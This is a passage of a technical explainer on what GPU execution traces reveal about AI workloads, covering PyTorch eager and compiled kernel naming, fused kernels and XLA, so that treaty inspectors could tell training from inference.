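# Graph compilers, fused GPU kernels and what execution traces still reveal about a workload

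## What a GPU trace records and why inspectors would read it

A GPU trace is a timed record of the work a program sends to a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip companies use to train and run large AI models. Engineers make traces with a tool called a profiler, usually to learn why a program is slow. They look for times when the chip sat idle, or for the one step that takes most of the time.

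A trace could also help someone outside the company find out what kind of job the chip was doing, especially whether it was training a model or only running one. *InferNet* (Anwar, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definitions. In training, the program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error in its output, which a loss function measures. In inference, the trained model makes predictions on new data. Traces are hard for an outsider to interpret because much modern AI software merges many mathematical steps into a single GPU program with a machine-generated name, so the trace no longer lists each step separately.

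### The inspection setting

Suppose two states agree that each may keep running AI models for its users but must limit the training of new ones. Each declares its large computing clusters, and an inspector receives traces from them. The inspector must use these traces to judge whether a cluster its owner calls an inference cluster has run only inference.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two problems: confirming that the declared uses of AI chips are accurate, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. Traces are relevant to declared clusters but are little help with undeclared data centres. The paper is concerned with thousands of chips running for months, and one of its proposals is to use security features in the chips to ensure an activity log for confidential analysis. It also lists as an open problem how to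 verify a workload's code from its kernels and memory when the owner may have obfuscated it. Ordinary optimization makes this harder too, even when the owner has nothing to hide.

Trace files are large. In *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026), a study of training across many GPUs, each process wrote its own trace, and 50 to 100 training iterations produced several gigabytes per workload. The GPUs also did not share a clock, so their start times could not be aligned directly. An inspector would probably take samples and search them with software.

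### One entry, field by field

An operator is a mathematical step in a model, such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax, that has its own name in the software framework. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU across thousands of threads at once. One operator may need several kernels, and one kernel may carry out many operators. In eager mode, the default in the PyTorch framework, each operator runs as soon as the program reaches it, mostly with ready-made library kernels.

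AMD's *PyTorch traces in TraceLens* (2026) follows one image-processing layer down through the software. The Python code calls `nn.Conv2d`, and PyTorch turns the call into the operator `aten::conv2d`, which leads to a wrapper around the chip vendor's library. The library then queues the convolution kernel on the GPU. Everything except the convolution itself happens on the host, the ordinary processor that runs the program. The host side of a trace therefore contains nested calls, while the GPU side is a flat list of kernels and memory operations.

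A short recording in PyTorch's own test suite, of which the Android Open Source Project hosts a copy, has both sides. The program multiplies matrices five times, makes five small copies to the GPU, then multiplies five times more. The first multiplication appears on the host as the operator `aten::mm`, followed by a launch call, `cudaLaunchKernel`. On the GPU it appears as a kernel with these fields:

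- **Name:** `ampere_sgemm_128x64_nn`.
- **Start:** 1,929 microseconds after the launch call began. The host does not wait for the GPU, and in this recording it had issued all five multiplications before the GPU started the first.
- **Duration:** 9,296 microseconds.
- **Correlation ID:** 3074, the same number that the launch call carries. A reader can follow it from the kernel back to the host, and from there to the operator.

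The test file leaves out two further fields, grid size and stream, which NVIDIA's profiling interface records for every kernel. A GPU runs a kernel's threads in blocks, and the grid size is the number of blocks along each of three dimensions. In *cuBLAS launch 5 times threads blocks more than expected*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user multiplies two matrices to get a result of 2048 by 512. The kernel computes the result in tiles of 128 by 128, which takes 16 × 4 blocks, so the recorded grid size is 16 × 4 × 1. Someone who knows the tile size can estimate the size of the result from the grid size, but not how many products are summed for each entry. Even that estimate is unreliable, because a related kernel for the same problem size, with the inputs laid out differently, launched 4 × 16 × 6 blocks.

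A stream is a queue on the GPU. Kernels in one stream run in the order the host issued them, and kernels in different streams may overlap. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* used the stream field to work out which group of GPUs each communication kernel belonged to, since PyTorch gives every such group its own stream.

The GPU side of a trace does not directly record the mathematics. The kernel record in NVIDIA's *CUpti_ActivityKernel* has fields for name, times, grid, block, stream, registers and memory per thread, but none for the operator or the shapes of the tensors (the arrays of numbers on which operators work). NVIDIA has since replaced this record with a newer version, which keeps the times, stream and grid. Shapes come from the host program. A sample entry in AMD's *Performance report column reference* (2026) shows the operator `aten::addmm` with inputs of 1024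 by 512, 512 by 256 and 256, all in a 16-bit number format. The profiler records shapes only if somebody has switched that option on. *torch.profiler* (2020), the reference page for PyTorch's profiler, lists shapes, call stacks and memory use as off by default. An inspection agreement would have to specify these settings, because otherwise the host side could arrive nearly empty even if nobody had tampered with it.

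### Reading an eager trace

An eager trace that includes both the host and GPU sides reads almost like a list of operators. Even by itself, the GPU side of the test recording is legible, showing five multiplications, then five copies, then five more multiplications. The host also ran `aten::select` several times, but these calls left no GPU activity in the trace because selecting part of a tensor only creates a new reference to data already there.

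The kernel names take some practice to read. In `ampere_sgemm_128x64_nn`, "ampere" is a generation of NVIDIA chips, "sgemm" is an old abbreviation for single-precision general matrix multiplication, and "128x64" is the tile size. A reply in *What is the meaning of Operations in Nsight Systems?*, another forum thread, mistakenly guesses that such a pair of numbers is probably the matrix size. The final "nn" means that the kernel transposes neither input.

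Hugging Face's *Profiling in PyTorch (Part 1)* (2026) traces a multiplication followed by an addition. The multiplication runs as `ampere_bf16_s16816gemm_bf16_128x256_ldg8_f2f_stages_64x3_nn`. This name has the same parts, but with a different number format (16-bit bf16) and a larger tile. "16816" refers to the size of the small matrix product that the chip's dedicated hardware performs in one instruction.

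Kernels from PyTorch itself can be plainer. A log from Neutrino, a tool for probing GPU kernels, contains a kernel whose long name includes `vectorized_elementwise_kernel`, `FillFunctor` and `Half`. This kernel fills a tensor of 16-bit numbers with a constant. The grid has 32,768 blocks of 128 threads. If each thread fills four elements, as a 4 in the name suggests, the tensor has about 16.8 million elements, which would fit a 4096 by 4096 matrix or a 2048 by 8192 matrix equally well.

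Decoding these names relies on convention, because no standard governs them. A reply in the forum thread *Ampere_sgemm_128x128_nn* says, "You won't find these kernels documented anywhere." In *What is this kernel 'nvjet_tst_112x64_64x9_1x2_h_bz_bias_TNN'?*, a user complains that names like this one, from more recent NVIDIA library kernels, no longer identify even the chip generation. The reply is that the names are probably meant for people who can see the source code.

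### Forward pass, backward pass and optimizer step

In the forward pass, the model turns an input into an output, layer by layer. A typical layer multiplies its input X by a matrix of weights W to get Y = XW, then applies some operators that need less compute, such as a normalization. Of the steps in this list, inference uses only the forward pass. A language model runs one forward pass for each new token, or each small group of tokens, that it produces.

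The backward pass starts from the loss and works back through the layers, computing how the loss would change with each number. If G is the derivative of the loss with respect to Y, the layer computes GWᵀ, which the previous layer needs, and XᵀG, the weight gradient, which is used to update W. Training therefore takes three multiplications for each one in the forward pass, and the one for the weight gradient typically has different proportions from the other two. AMD notes that the backward pass typically runs more kernels than the forward pass. The backward pass is easy to spot on the host because PyTorch runs it on a separate thread with a name like `pt_autograd_0`. It is less obvious on the GPU, since both passes call the same library and launch similar kernels.

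The optimizer step uses the weight gradients to change the weights. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight w: one of its gradient g and one of g². Leaving out a small correction for the first steps, the update is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η·m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ set how fast the averages forget, and ε prevents division by zero. An example in PyTorch's documentation writes all three results back to memory at every step. There are no matrix multiplications in this, only simple arithmetic on tensors as large as the model itself. PyTorch's source code also marks the step by name, so that a full eager trace contains the label `optimizer.step`, as *Accurate GPU Memory Prediction for Deep Learning Jobs through Dynamic Analysis* (2025) points out. An inspector with that label in hand would hardly need anything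 else, provided the label is honest.

### Why software fuses operators

Many operators are element-wise, which means that each number in the result depends only on the number in the same position of the input. Take a 4096 by 4096 tensor of 16-bit numbers, which occupies 33.6 megabytes, and apply three element-wise operators: multiply everything by a constant, add another constant, replace negative values with zero. In eager mode each operator is a separate kernel. Each one reads the whole tensor from the GPU's main memory and writes the whole result back:

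3 × (33.6 MB read + 33.6 MB written) ≈ 201 MB

A fused kernel reads each number once, does all three operations while the number sits in the chip's registers, and writes once:

33.6 MB read + 33.6 MB written ≈ 67 MB

On a GPU that moves 2 terabytes per second, the separate kernels take about 101 microseconds and the fused one about 34, if we ignore caches. Both versions do the same arithmetic, about 50 million operations, which a modern GPU finishes in a few microseconds. Nearly all the time is spent moving data, and fusion removes two thirds of that movement. It also removes two kernel launches and the need to store two intermediate results in memory.

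Given the threefold gain, an engineer would fuse kernels unless there was a reason not to. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (Chu and Li, 2026) describes how PyTorch's compiler routinely fuses groups of element-wise operators, reductions and normalizations into kernels with generated names such as `triton_poi_fused_relu_addmm_0`. Inspectors should therefore expect a trace full of fused kernels from any competently engineered inference service or training run, and such a trace is not a sign of concealment.

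### Name, structure and effect

Fusion damages some kinds of evidence in a trace more than others, so it helps to distinguish kernel names, the structure of the launches, and the physical behavior of the work.

The kernel name is a label that software attaches, and it is the easiest evidence to read and to lose. In the forum thread *How to enable Tensor core for cublasSgemmBatched on H100?*, a user changes one numerical precision setting, and the profiler then lists a generic `cutlass` kernel instead of one whose name spelled out its number formats and tile size. The user had to work out by elimination that it was the same multiplication. This happened without a graph compiler or any attempt to hide the workload. AMD calls kernel names "cryptic and ambiguous" and adds that the same name can stand for different computations, depending on shapes and number formats.

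Structure covers the number of launches, their order, their streams and grid sizes, and the tensor shapes where the host recorded them. It can survive even when kernel names are lost. Hugging Face notes that before the library launches a matrix multiplication, the host queries how many blocks of the kernel will fit on one of the GPU's processors at a time, whereas a simple addition needs no such query. In an eager trace, this query identifies the heavy kernels regardless of their names.

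A kernel's physical effects are the time it takes, the data it moves and the power it draws. An ordinary trace records only the time. NVIDIA's Nsight Compute can measure memory traffic inside kernels, but it has to run the workload again, and Chu and Li needed four to eight complete passes for their measurements. Measuring power requires a sensor. Durations also vary between identical runs. When Hugging Face repeated one multiplication on the same data, it usually took about 580 microseconds, but the mean of five runs was 1,084 because the GPU occasionally slowed down, so a single duration is weak evidence, though thousands of them may be good evidence.

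In the fusion example, one launch of a kernel with a generated name replaces three launches of kernels with readable names, and memory traffic falls to a third. The output tensor is the same size as before, so the fused kernel still writes all 33.6 megabytes of it.

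## How torch.compile turns operators into generated kernels

Many of the machine-generated names in a PyTorch trace come from `torch.compile`, PyTorch's graph compiler, which collects many operators into a graph and generates kernels for the whole graph. The programmer enables it by wrapping a model in one call. TorchDynamo then captures the graph, AOTAutograd adds the backward pass, and TorchInductor generates the kernels. These components pass intermediate graphs describing the computation from one to the next, and each graph contains a little less of the original program than the one before.

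### From Python to a GPU binary

In March 2024, a user compiled a function that multiplies two tensors of ten numbers, `return a * b`, and posted a debug log with the output of every compilation stage in *TorchInductor*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum.

TorchDynamo follows the Python bytecode, the low-level instructions that Python compiles a program into, and records each tensor operation. Its graph for this function has two inputs, `l_a_` and `l_b_`, one multiplication and one output. A comment above the multiplication gives the source file, the line number and the code on that line, so little is missing at this stage except Python's control flow. If TorchDynamo reaches code it cannot capture, it ends the graph, lets Python run that code normally, then starts a new graph. PyTorch's term for this is a graph break.

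AOTAutograd rewrites the graph in ATen operators, PyTorch's basic operator set. The multiplication becomes `torch.ops.aten.mul.Tensor`, and the inputs become `arg0_1` and `arg1_1`. The programmer's variable names are gone, but the graph keeps the comment with the source line and gives each input's number format and shape, `f32[10]`.

The toy function needs no gradients, but for a training step AOTAutograd also derives the backward pass. It does this once, at compile time, whereas eager PyTorch does it in every step from the operators that have just run. AOTAutograd traces the forward and backward operators into one joint graph, then splits it in two. The forward graph returns the model's output and the intermediate results the backward graph needs. Some quick forward operators appear in both graphs, because recomputing a result can take less time than storing it and reading it back.

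The rest of the compiler handles the two graphs separately. A training run without graph breaks produces two compiled files, one for each graph, according to PyTorch's *TorchInductor GPU Profiling* (2023). An inspector could answer much of their question from those files, but they are stored on the host's disk and are not part of the trace.

While tracing, PyTorch also decomposes complicated operators into simpler ones. The activation function SiLU, for instance, is

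silu(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and the compiler can replace it with a negation, an exponential, an addition and a division. The graph then has no SiLU operator, but each of the new nodes keeps a record of the ATen operator it replaced. TorchInductor uses that record later, when it names the kernel.

TorchInductor turns each operator into a small function that computes one element of the result. The function in the log loads element i of the first input, loads element i of the second, multiplies them and returns the product. Alongside this function, TorchInductor stores the range (ten elements) and the operator it came from (`mul`). If another operator needs the product, TorchInductor can insert the calculation into that operator's function, so the product doesn't have to be written to GPU memory and read back. *Why is pytorch compile so fast?* (Turnansky, 2026) calls this merging of dependent operators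 vertical fusion.

Finally, TorchInductor writes each group of operators as a kernel in Triton, a GPU programming language whose compiler produces the binary. The log shows the comment `Original ATen: [aten.mul]` above the kernel, but the compiler discards comments. The binary consists of machine instructions and a function name, and that name is the only information about the original operators that can reach the GPU side of a trace.

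### What stays outside the generated kernels

TorchInductor writes nearly all of its kernels from scratch. Its developers name two exceptions in *TorchInductor*: matrix multiplication and convolution. For these, it uses the same library kernels as eager mode by default, but it also has ready-made Triton templates to which it can attach the element-wise operators that follow. An older settings file in PyTorch's source code lists ATen, Triton and NVIDIA's CUTLASS as possible sources of a matrix multiplication kernel. The compiler compares the candidates' speed only if the user turns on autotuning, which is a slow search.

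So the largest kernels in a compiled trace often have the same names as in an eager trace. PyTorch's guide breaks down the GPU time of mixnet_l, an image model, in the forward graph of a training run. Library kernels for matrix multiplication and convolution account for 56.57% and generated element-wise kernels for 28.58%, with the two kinds of generated reduction at 13.85% and 3.89%. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because profiling slows the kernels a little.)

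TorchInductor usually does not generate kernels for attention either. PyTorch's built-in attention operator calls a hand-written kernel, and the compiler keeps that call. The compiler also cannot look inside a custom operator that a programmer has added to PyTorch. PyTorch's *Profiling to understand torch.compile performance* (2023) explains that in such cases TorchInductor falls back on the original implementation, and the operator appears in the trace as it would in eager mode. Programmers can also put their own Triton kernels into a compiled model, as Ulgen demonstrates in *Using User-Defined Triton Kernels with torch.compile*. These kernels appear in the GPU trace under roughly the names their authors chose, which may be informative or meaningless.

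A compiled trace therefore alternates between library kernels for the heavy arithmetic and generated kernels for the lighter steps. The host-side launch calls distinguish the two kinds even when the kernel names don't. Triton kernels use `cuLaunchKernel`, while ATen kernels typically use `cudaLaunchKernel`.

### Decoding a generated name

The kernel name `triton_poi_fused__unsafe_view_mul_silu_2` comes from AMD's *Triton kernel performance model in TraceLens* (2026), which documents the company's tool for analysing PyTorch traces. PyTorch 2.6.0's source code builds such names by joining four parts with underscores: the word "triton", a category, a list of operators and a counter.

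- `poi` is the category, pointwise, which is another word for element-wise.
- `fused` opens the list of operators. It appears even when there is nothing to fuse, as in `triton_poi_fused_mul_0`, the name TorchInductor gave to the single multiplication in the debug log.
- `_unsafe_view`, `mul` and `silu` are the operators. The double underscore arises because `_unsafe_view` itself begins with one. It only changes the shape that PyTorch attaches to a tensor and does no arithmetic.
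- `2` is the counter. AMD describes it as marking the second kernel, but the kernels in AMD's own example start at 0, so this is the third.

The category is the first three letters of a longer term, and there are six:

| Prefix | Category | What the kernel does |
|---|---|---|
| `poi` | pointwise | Applies element-wise operators such as add, multiply or SiLU |
| `red` | reduction | Combines many elements into one, as in a sum or mean, by looping over them in pieces |
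| `per` | persistent reduction | Does the same, but holds the whole row in fast memory on the chip |
| `tem` | template | Runs a ready-made Triton design, usually a matrix multiplication |
| `for` | foreach | Applies the same operation to a list of separate tensors |
| `spl` | split scan | Computes running totals, with the work split into parts |

The difference between `red` and `per` is mostly size. According to AMD, the compiler chooses the persistent version for up to about 1,024 elements. *A small inductor optimization ablation study*, another post on PyTorch's developer forum, explains the benefit with softmax, which needs several reductions over the same numbers. An ordinary reduction kernel reloads those numbers for each reduction, which a persistent kernel avoids. A PyTorch blog post on the kernel `triton_per_fused_add_mul_sum_0` wrongly explains "per" as "per-reduction" instead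 of "persistent".

The operator list is less exact than it looks. It is alphabetical, and PyTorch's *Have kernel names include fused ops*, the change that introduced these lists, came with a warning that the order may not match the order of execution. Each operator also appears only once. AMD's example includes RMSNorm, a normalization that computes

x · (mean(x²) + ε)^(−1/2) · w

for each row x, with learned weights w. The kernel is `triton_red_fused_add_mean_mul_pow_rsqrt_0`. There are two multiplications in the formula and one `mul` in the name. For large kernels, PyTorch's settings file in version 2.6.0 also caps the list at ten operators.

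By default, the list contains operators as they were before decomposition, so `silu` appears in the name even though the kernel may contain only an exponential and a division. RMSNorm does not appear because the model's programmer wrote the formula in elementary operators, so there was no larger operator to record.

The counter is a poor identifier because it restarts in every compiled graph, so the forward and backward graphs of one model can each have a kernel number 0. A name like `triton__3` therefore identifies a kernel only within one compiled module. PyTorch's developers ran into this problem when they looked for slow kernels, and began to identify each kernel by a hash of its code instead.

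### Why "for" kernels often point to an optimizer step

In the forward pass, each layer needs the output of the layer before it, which limits how much work can run in parallel. But once the backward pass has produced the gradients, Adam applies the same formula to every weight matrix, and no update depends on another. The compiler can therefore combine many updates into one kernel instead of launching separate kernels for every matrix, which compiler engineers call horizontal fusion. AMD's example of a `for` kernel is an optimizer update across all parameters.

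The `triton_for_` prefix only hints at an optimizer step. One of PyTorch's tests adds three pairs of 4 by 4 matrices with a single list operation and no optimizer, and the resulting kernel is still named `triton_for_fused_0`. The name also omits the operator `add`. The kernel's host-side event lists nine shapes, all 4 by 4, for six inputs and three outputs. In a real optimizer step, the shapes would be those of the model's weight matrices, and an inspector would learn much more from them than from the prefix.

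A training run can include an optimizer step even if its trace has no `for` kernel. Compiling a model does not compile its optimizer, and many training programs leave the optimizer in eager mode, where its kernels appear under library names.

In *Explicit horizontal fusion with foreach_map and torch.compile*, Lazos compiles an Adam optimizer update for ten layers, each with a 1,024 by 1,024 weight matrix. He writes Adam as a set of operations on lists and prints the code that TorchInductor generates. The identifier `0_inference` appears at the top of the output, even though the graph updates a model's weights and is therefore part of training. The compiler uses this label because Lazos turned off gradient tracking for the update, as optimizers normally do, so the graph needs no backward pass of its own. An inspector who relied on the word "inference" in compiler logs would mistake this part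 of training for inference.

The first kernel in the same output, `cpp_fused__foreach_copy_0`, also has a misleading name. It adds 1 to each of ten step counters, but its name refers only to the copy, not the addition. The kernel runs on the host processor and would not appear in a trace, because PyTorch's profiler does not record the host-processor kernels that TorchInductor generates.

### When a backward kernel's name contains "backward"

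The operators used in a backward pass depend on whether PyTorch has a dedicated operator for each derivative. PyTorch's guide to profiling compiled code includes a short program that applies `x.sin().relu()` and then runs the backward pass. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and its derivative has its own ATen operator, `threshold_backward`. The derivative of sine has no dedicated operator, so PyTorch uses the ordinary operators `cos` and `mul` to multiply the gradient passed back from ReLU by cos(x).

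Under the naming rule, a kernel that fuses the derivatives of sine and ReLU would be `triton_poi_fused_cos_mul_threshold_backward_0`. Without the ReLU, it would be `triton_poi_fused_cos_mul_0`. Both names are inferred from the rule, not copied from a trace. The shorter name could just as well belong to inference, because many language models encode word positions by multiplying by sines and cosines. Multiplication is also ambiguous, because its backward pass uses `mul` too. For a · b, the gradient with respect to a is G · b, where G is the incoming gradient.

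The name of a forward kernel can also contain the word "backward". When AOTAutograd splits the joint graph, it may put part of a derivative, such as the record of which ReLU values were positive, into the forward graph to reduce how much must be stored. The name then shows that the program was preparing for a backward pass, although it may never have run one.

Some forward kernel names also suggest training. In the forward graph of mixnet_l, for example, the reduction that takes the most time is `triton_red_fused__native_batch_norm_legit_functional_16`. During training, batch normalization computes the mean and variance of the current batch, which requires a reduction. In inference it normally uses averages stored during training, so it needs only element-wise arithmetic. A batch normalization kernel with the prefix `red` therefore suggests that the model was in training mode. This is more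 useful for image models than for language models, which mostly use normalizations that work the same way in training and inference.

### The setting that makes names generic

The descriptive name reaches the GPU only when the setting `unique_kernel_names` is on. When it is off, TorchInductor gives every kernel's GPU function the same name, `triton_`. (AMD describes the generic names as numbered, `triton_0` and `triton_1`, but in the version 2.6.0 source code the function name has no number.) In one line of the debug log from March 2024, the Python code refers to the kernel as `triton_poi_fused_mul_0`, while the function inside it is named `triton_`.

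The setting exists because kernel names affect compilation time. Triton caches compiled kernels and reuses them for identical code. Two kernels with the same arithmetic but different names count as different code, so giving them the same name avoids a second compilation.

According to AMD, generated kernels have had descriptive names by default since PyTorch 2.6, and the source code confirms this. In an older version of PyTorch, users had to set the environment variable `TORCHINDUCTOR_UNIQUE_KERNEL_NAMES` to 1 to get these names. In version 2.6.0, the setting is on unless the user turns it off. PyTorch's *TorchInductor GPU Profiling*, last updated in December 2025, still describes descriptive names as off by default.

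The PyTorch version therefore affects how an inspector should read a trace full of `triton_` kernels. In versions 2.4 and 2.5, these names are the default. From 2.6 on, they mean that somebody changed a setting, though perhaps only to save compilation time. Changing the setting back does not rename kernels that are already compiled, because their names are fixed in the binary at compilation.

The descriptive name may still be on the host side. In 2023 a change named *Add CPU-side profiler event for triton kernels w/ python wrapper* gave each generated kernel a host-side event with its descriptive name, so that engineers could keep generic names on the GPU and still identify their kernels. A later change did the same for template and foreach kernels, and according to a comment in the 2.6.0 source code, the profiler's name stays complete when the setting is off. If the trace includes the host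 side, the correlation ID links a generically named GPU kernel to the event with its full name.

### One kernel worked through

AMD's example is a single block of a transformer, the usual architecture for language models. It processes a batch of 8 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long, with 2,048 numbers per token in 16-bit format. AMD traced it with PyTorch 2.11 on one of its MI300X chips. The table of results lists two generated kernels for RMSNorm, one for SwiGLU and one for an addition, but none for the matrix multiplications or attention.

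SwiGLU is the step between the matrix multiplications in the second half of the block. Two multiplications expand each token from 2,048 numbers to 8,192, giving tensors A and B, and the kernel computes silu(A) · B. This is `triton_poi_fused__unsafe_view_mul_silu_2`. Each tensor has

8 × 4,096 × 8,192 = 268,435,456 elements

and at two bytes per element takes up 536,870,912 bytes. The kernel reads A and B and writes the result over one of them, so it moves three times that amount:

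3 × 536,870,912 = 1,610,612,736 bytes

AMD reports 1,536 MB of memory traffic for the fused kernel, counting a megabyte as 1,024 × 1,024 bytes. In eager mode, SiLU would read one tensor and write one, and the multiplication would read two and write one. Those five transfers of 512 MB total 2,560 MB, so fusion cuts memory traffic by 40%.

To estimate the arithmetic, TraceLens takes the operators from the name and looks up a price for each. SiLU costs four operations per element, multiplication one and `_unsafe_view` none:

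5 × 268,435,456 = 1,342,177,280 operations

The SwiGLU kernel ran for 505.3 microseconds, moving 3.19 terabytes and performing 2.66 trillion operations per second. The matrix multiplication that produces A takes about 1.1 trillion operations, some 820 times as many as the SwiGLU kernel.

When kernels have generic names, TraceLens can still compute the element count, the bytes and the transfer rate. It gets the first two from the shapes and number formats that the profiler recorded when the host launched the kernel, and divides the bytes by the kernel's running time to get the rate. According to AMD, the operation count drops to zero because there is no list of operators to parse. This is a little surprising because PyTorch's source code keeps the full name on the host-side event, so a tool that read the name from there should be able to recover the count.

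An inspector would mainly lose operator identity, the knowledge of which operators the kernel carries out. Without it, a kernel that reads two tensors of 268 million elements and writes one of the same size could be SwiGLU, a plain addition, or part of a backward pass. Losing the operation count would matter less, because the count is already rough. TraceLens counts seven operations per element in the RMSNorm kernel, but the formula needs about five, using the number of operations AMD itself assigns to each operator. The figures differ because the kernel's name omits the second multiplication and includes two operators that run only once per row.

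TraceLens's byte count also appears to be too high for pointwise kernels with a separate output. TraceLens adds up the tensors the profiler lists and then adds one more write. This is right for the SwiGLU kernel, which overwrites an input, but a separate output can already be in the list. In PyTorch's test of the function `(x + y).sin().cos()`, the profiler lists three 4 by 4 tensors, the two inputs and the output, so the extra write would count the output twice.

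The 505.3 microseconds come from the GPU side of the trace, but the shapes used to calculate the element and byte counts come from the host side. PyTorch's test finds the kernel's name and input shapes even with GPU activity recording turned off. AMD found shapes on such events in actual traces from PyTorch 2.4 and 2.11, although PyTorch's profiling guide still describes them as having little besides a name and a launch. If the option to record shapes was off, TraceLens looks for the compiler's cache files on the host's disk, where element counts are rounded up to a power of two. The debug log, for example, gives a size hint of 16 for the tensors of ten numbers.

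### Markers around compiled regions

Since version 2.2, PyTorch's profiler has recorded an event labelled `Torch-Compiled Region` spanning each compiled stretch of the program. From version 2.5, the event also includes an identifier for the piece of Python code and a count of how many times PyTorch has compiled it. After a graph break, the regions appear nested inside one another.

An older marker, `CompiledFunction`, reveals more about the workload type. It appears only when at least one input to the graph requires gradients. It typically has a counterpart in the backward pass, `CompiledFunctionBackward`, and if the program runs that pass, the trace also contains a link between the two.

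`CompiledFunction` alone is weak evidence of training. PyTorch model weights require gradients by default, so an inference script that doesn't disable gradients can produce the marker too. `CompiledFunctionBackward` is much stronger evidence because it shows that a compiled backward pass ran. However, the main example in PyTorch's guide runs ResNet-18, an image model, forward and backward three times without calling an optimizer, so its trace has all the markers even though the weights do not change.

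These `CompiledFunction` markers also don't correspond one-to-one with layers or training steps, because each graph break cuts a `CompiledFunction` in two. The guide's example is a four-block model with a deliberate break after each of the first three blocks, so a single forward pass produces several of these events.

These markers are all host-side events, so a recording of GPU activity alone does not contain them. PyTorch can also label the phases of training through NVTX, NVIDIA's system for adding a program's own labels to a trace. In version 2.6.0 that option is off unless the user sets the environment variable `TORCHINDUCTOR_ANNOTATE_TRAINING`.

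## How XLA and TensorRT compile and name whole programs

`torch.compile` puts the forward and backward passes in separate graphs and often leaves the optimizer in eager mode. XLA, the compiler used by Google's JAX and TensorFlow, can compile all three as one program. TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running trained models, usually receives only a forward pass. XLA and TensorRT build names from their own descriptions of the program, so PyTorch's naming rules don't apply.

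### A training step as one program

In JAX, a programmer wraps a Python function in `jax.jit`. On the first call, JAX runs the function with placeholders instead of real tensors, records the array operations and passes the whole list to XLA. Google's tutorial *Profile and debug JAX on GPU with XProf and Nsight Systems* wraps a function called `train_step`, which computes the loss and its gradients, then subtracts 0.001 times the gradient from each weight. Because one jitted function contains all these operations, XLA receives the complete training step.

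The tutorial's model has two layers, with weight matrices W₁ (1,024 by 1,024) and W₂ (1,024 by 256), and processes 256 examples at a time. If X is the input and H the output of the first layer, the forward pass needs two matrix multiplications, XW₁ and HW₂. Let G be the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output, and G₁ the derivative with respect to XW₁. The backward pass then needs three more:

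- HᵀG, the weight gradient for W₂
- GW₂ᵀ, which carries the derivative back to the first layer
- XᵀG₁, the weight gradient for W₁

The step has five multiplications instead of six because the derivative with respect to X isn't needed. A second function in the tutorial, `forward_only`, has only the first two.

The tutorial also labels parts of its trace. One label, `sgd_update`, spans the call to `train_step`, so it covers the forward and backward passes as well as the optimizer step, though its name might suggest only the optimizer step. Ordinary Python labels can't mark these phases separately because they only work outside the compiled function.

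JAX names each compiled program, or module, by adding `jit_` to the name of its Python function, so `train_step` should appear as `jit_train_step`. This name is informative if the programmer named the function accurately. Operations outside any jitted function become their own tiny modules, and the logs in JAX's guide to slow compilation contain names such as `jit_add` and `jit_iota`.

### From HLO to kernels

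XLA's intermediate graph is called HLO, for "high-level operations". Each instruction has a name, an operation type, and the shape and number format of its result. The shapes are fixed, so halving the batch size in the tutorial makes XLA recompile the function.

OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Architecture Overview* follows a small JAX function, `-((a @ b) * 0.125)`, through the compiler. In the first HLO listing, the function consists of a change of number format, a matrix multiplication named `dot.6`, a multiplication by 0.125 and a negation, plus instructions that supply the constant. After optimization, a single fusion instruction, `triton_gemm_dot.6`, contains all of them. XLA compiles each fusion to one kernel, so these operations need only one launch.

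XLA has several ways of forming fusions. OpenXLA's *From HLO to Thunks* gives the order:

1. **Triton fusions.** XLA builds these around matrix multiplications, or around softmax and layer normalization, and generates them in the same language that TorchInductor uses. At this stage it may also replace operations with calls to vendor libraries.
2. **Priority fusion.** XLA uses a cost model to decide which operations to merge. If several later operations need a result, XLA may copy the calculation into all of them, so one operator in the source can end up in several kernels.
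3. **Multi-output fusion.** This merges operations that share an input, or keeps an intermediate result as an extra output so that other operations can still use it.

The cost model may be fairly new, because *Operator Fusion in XLA* (2023) describes fusion as a set of rules written by experienced developers. An inspector comparing traces from different XLA versions should therefore expect the same program to split into different kernels.

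XLA also uses NVIDIA's cuBLAS for matrix multiplication, cuDNN for convolutions and other neural-network operations, and NCCL for communication between GPUs. Kernels from these libraries keep the vendor's names. XLA's autotuning can time the library against XLA's own generated code, so the same matrix multiplication may have a library name on one GPU and an XLA name on another.

Fusion can make the phases of training harder to tell apart. In Google's tutorial, the new W₁ is W₁ − 0.001 · XᵀG₁, which takes a matrix multiplication, a multiplication by a constant and a subtraction. This is close to the pattern in OpenXLA's example, so XLA could plausibly compute the weight gradient and update the weights in the same kernel. That is less likely when several GPUs share the training, because they normally have to combine their gradients before the update.

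XLA may also run the instructions in any order that respects their dependencies, and it looks for one that keeps peak memory low. It can update W₂ before computing the gradient for W₁, so an inspector may not find a separate optimizer phase at the end of each step.

### How kernels get their names

XLA normally names a GPU function after its fusion instruction, replacing characters that a function name can't contain. For example, `triton_gemm_dot.6` becomes `triton_gemm_dot_6`. (More recent versions begin such names with `gemm_fusion_dot`.) The name includes only the matrix multiplication, whereas TorchInductor would also have included the negation. The 6 comes from the numbering of the HLO instructions, not the size of the matrices.

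For other fusions, the name usually combines the kind of fusion with its most important operation. OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Emitters* calls this operation the "hero", and XLA chooses one of seven code generators according to its type. MaxText is Google's JAX code for training language models, and SkillsMP hosts an AMD guide to MaxText traces that lists several families of kernels:

- **`loop_convert_fusion`** changes number formats. "Loop" means that XLA divides the work according to the elements of the output.
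- **`loop_transpose_fusion`** rearranges a tensor. This has nothing to do with the `transpose` label for gradients.
- **`input_scatter_fusion`** writes or adds values at positions given by a list of indices. "Input" means that XLA divides the work according to the elements of an input.

The last family is consistent with a training run. A language model looks up a row of a table for each token, and the backward pass adds each token's gradient to the corresponding row, which is a scatter. But inference can also use a scatter, for example to store results for new tokens in a cache, so the name alone is weak evidence of training.

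### What the metadata adds

HLO instructions can also carry metadata that gives the framework operation they came from. TensorFlow's *Use XLA with tf.function* prints the unoptimized HLO of a full training step for a model with one layer, which sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes. Training uses batches of 100 images, but the printed version is for the 10,000 test images, each with 784 pixels. Three of its instructions come from different phases:

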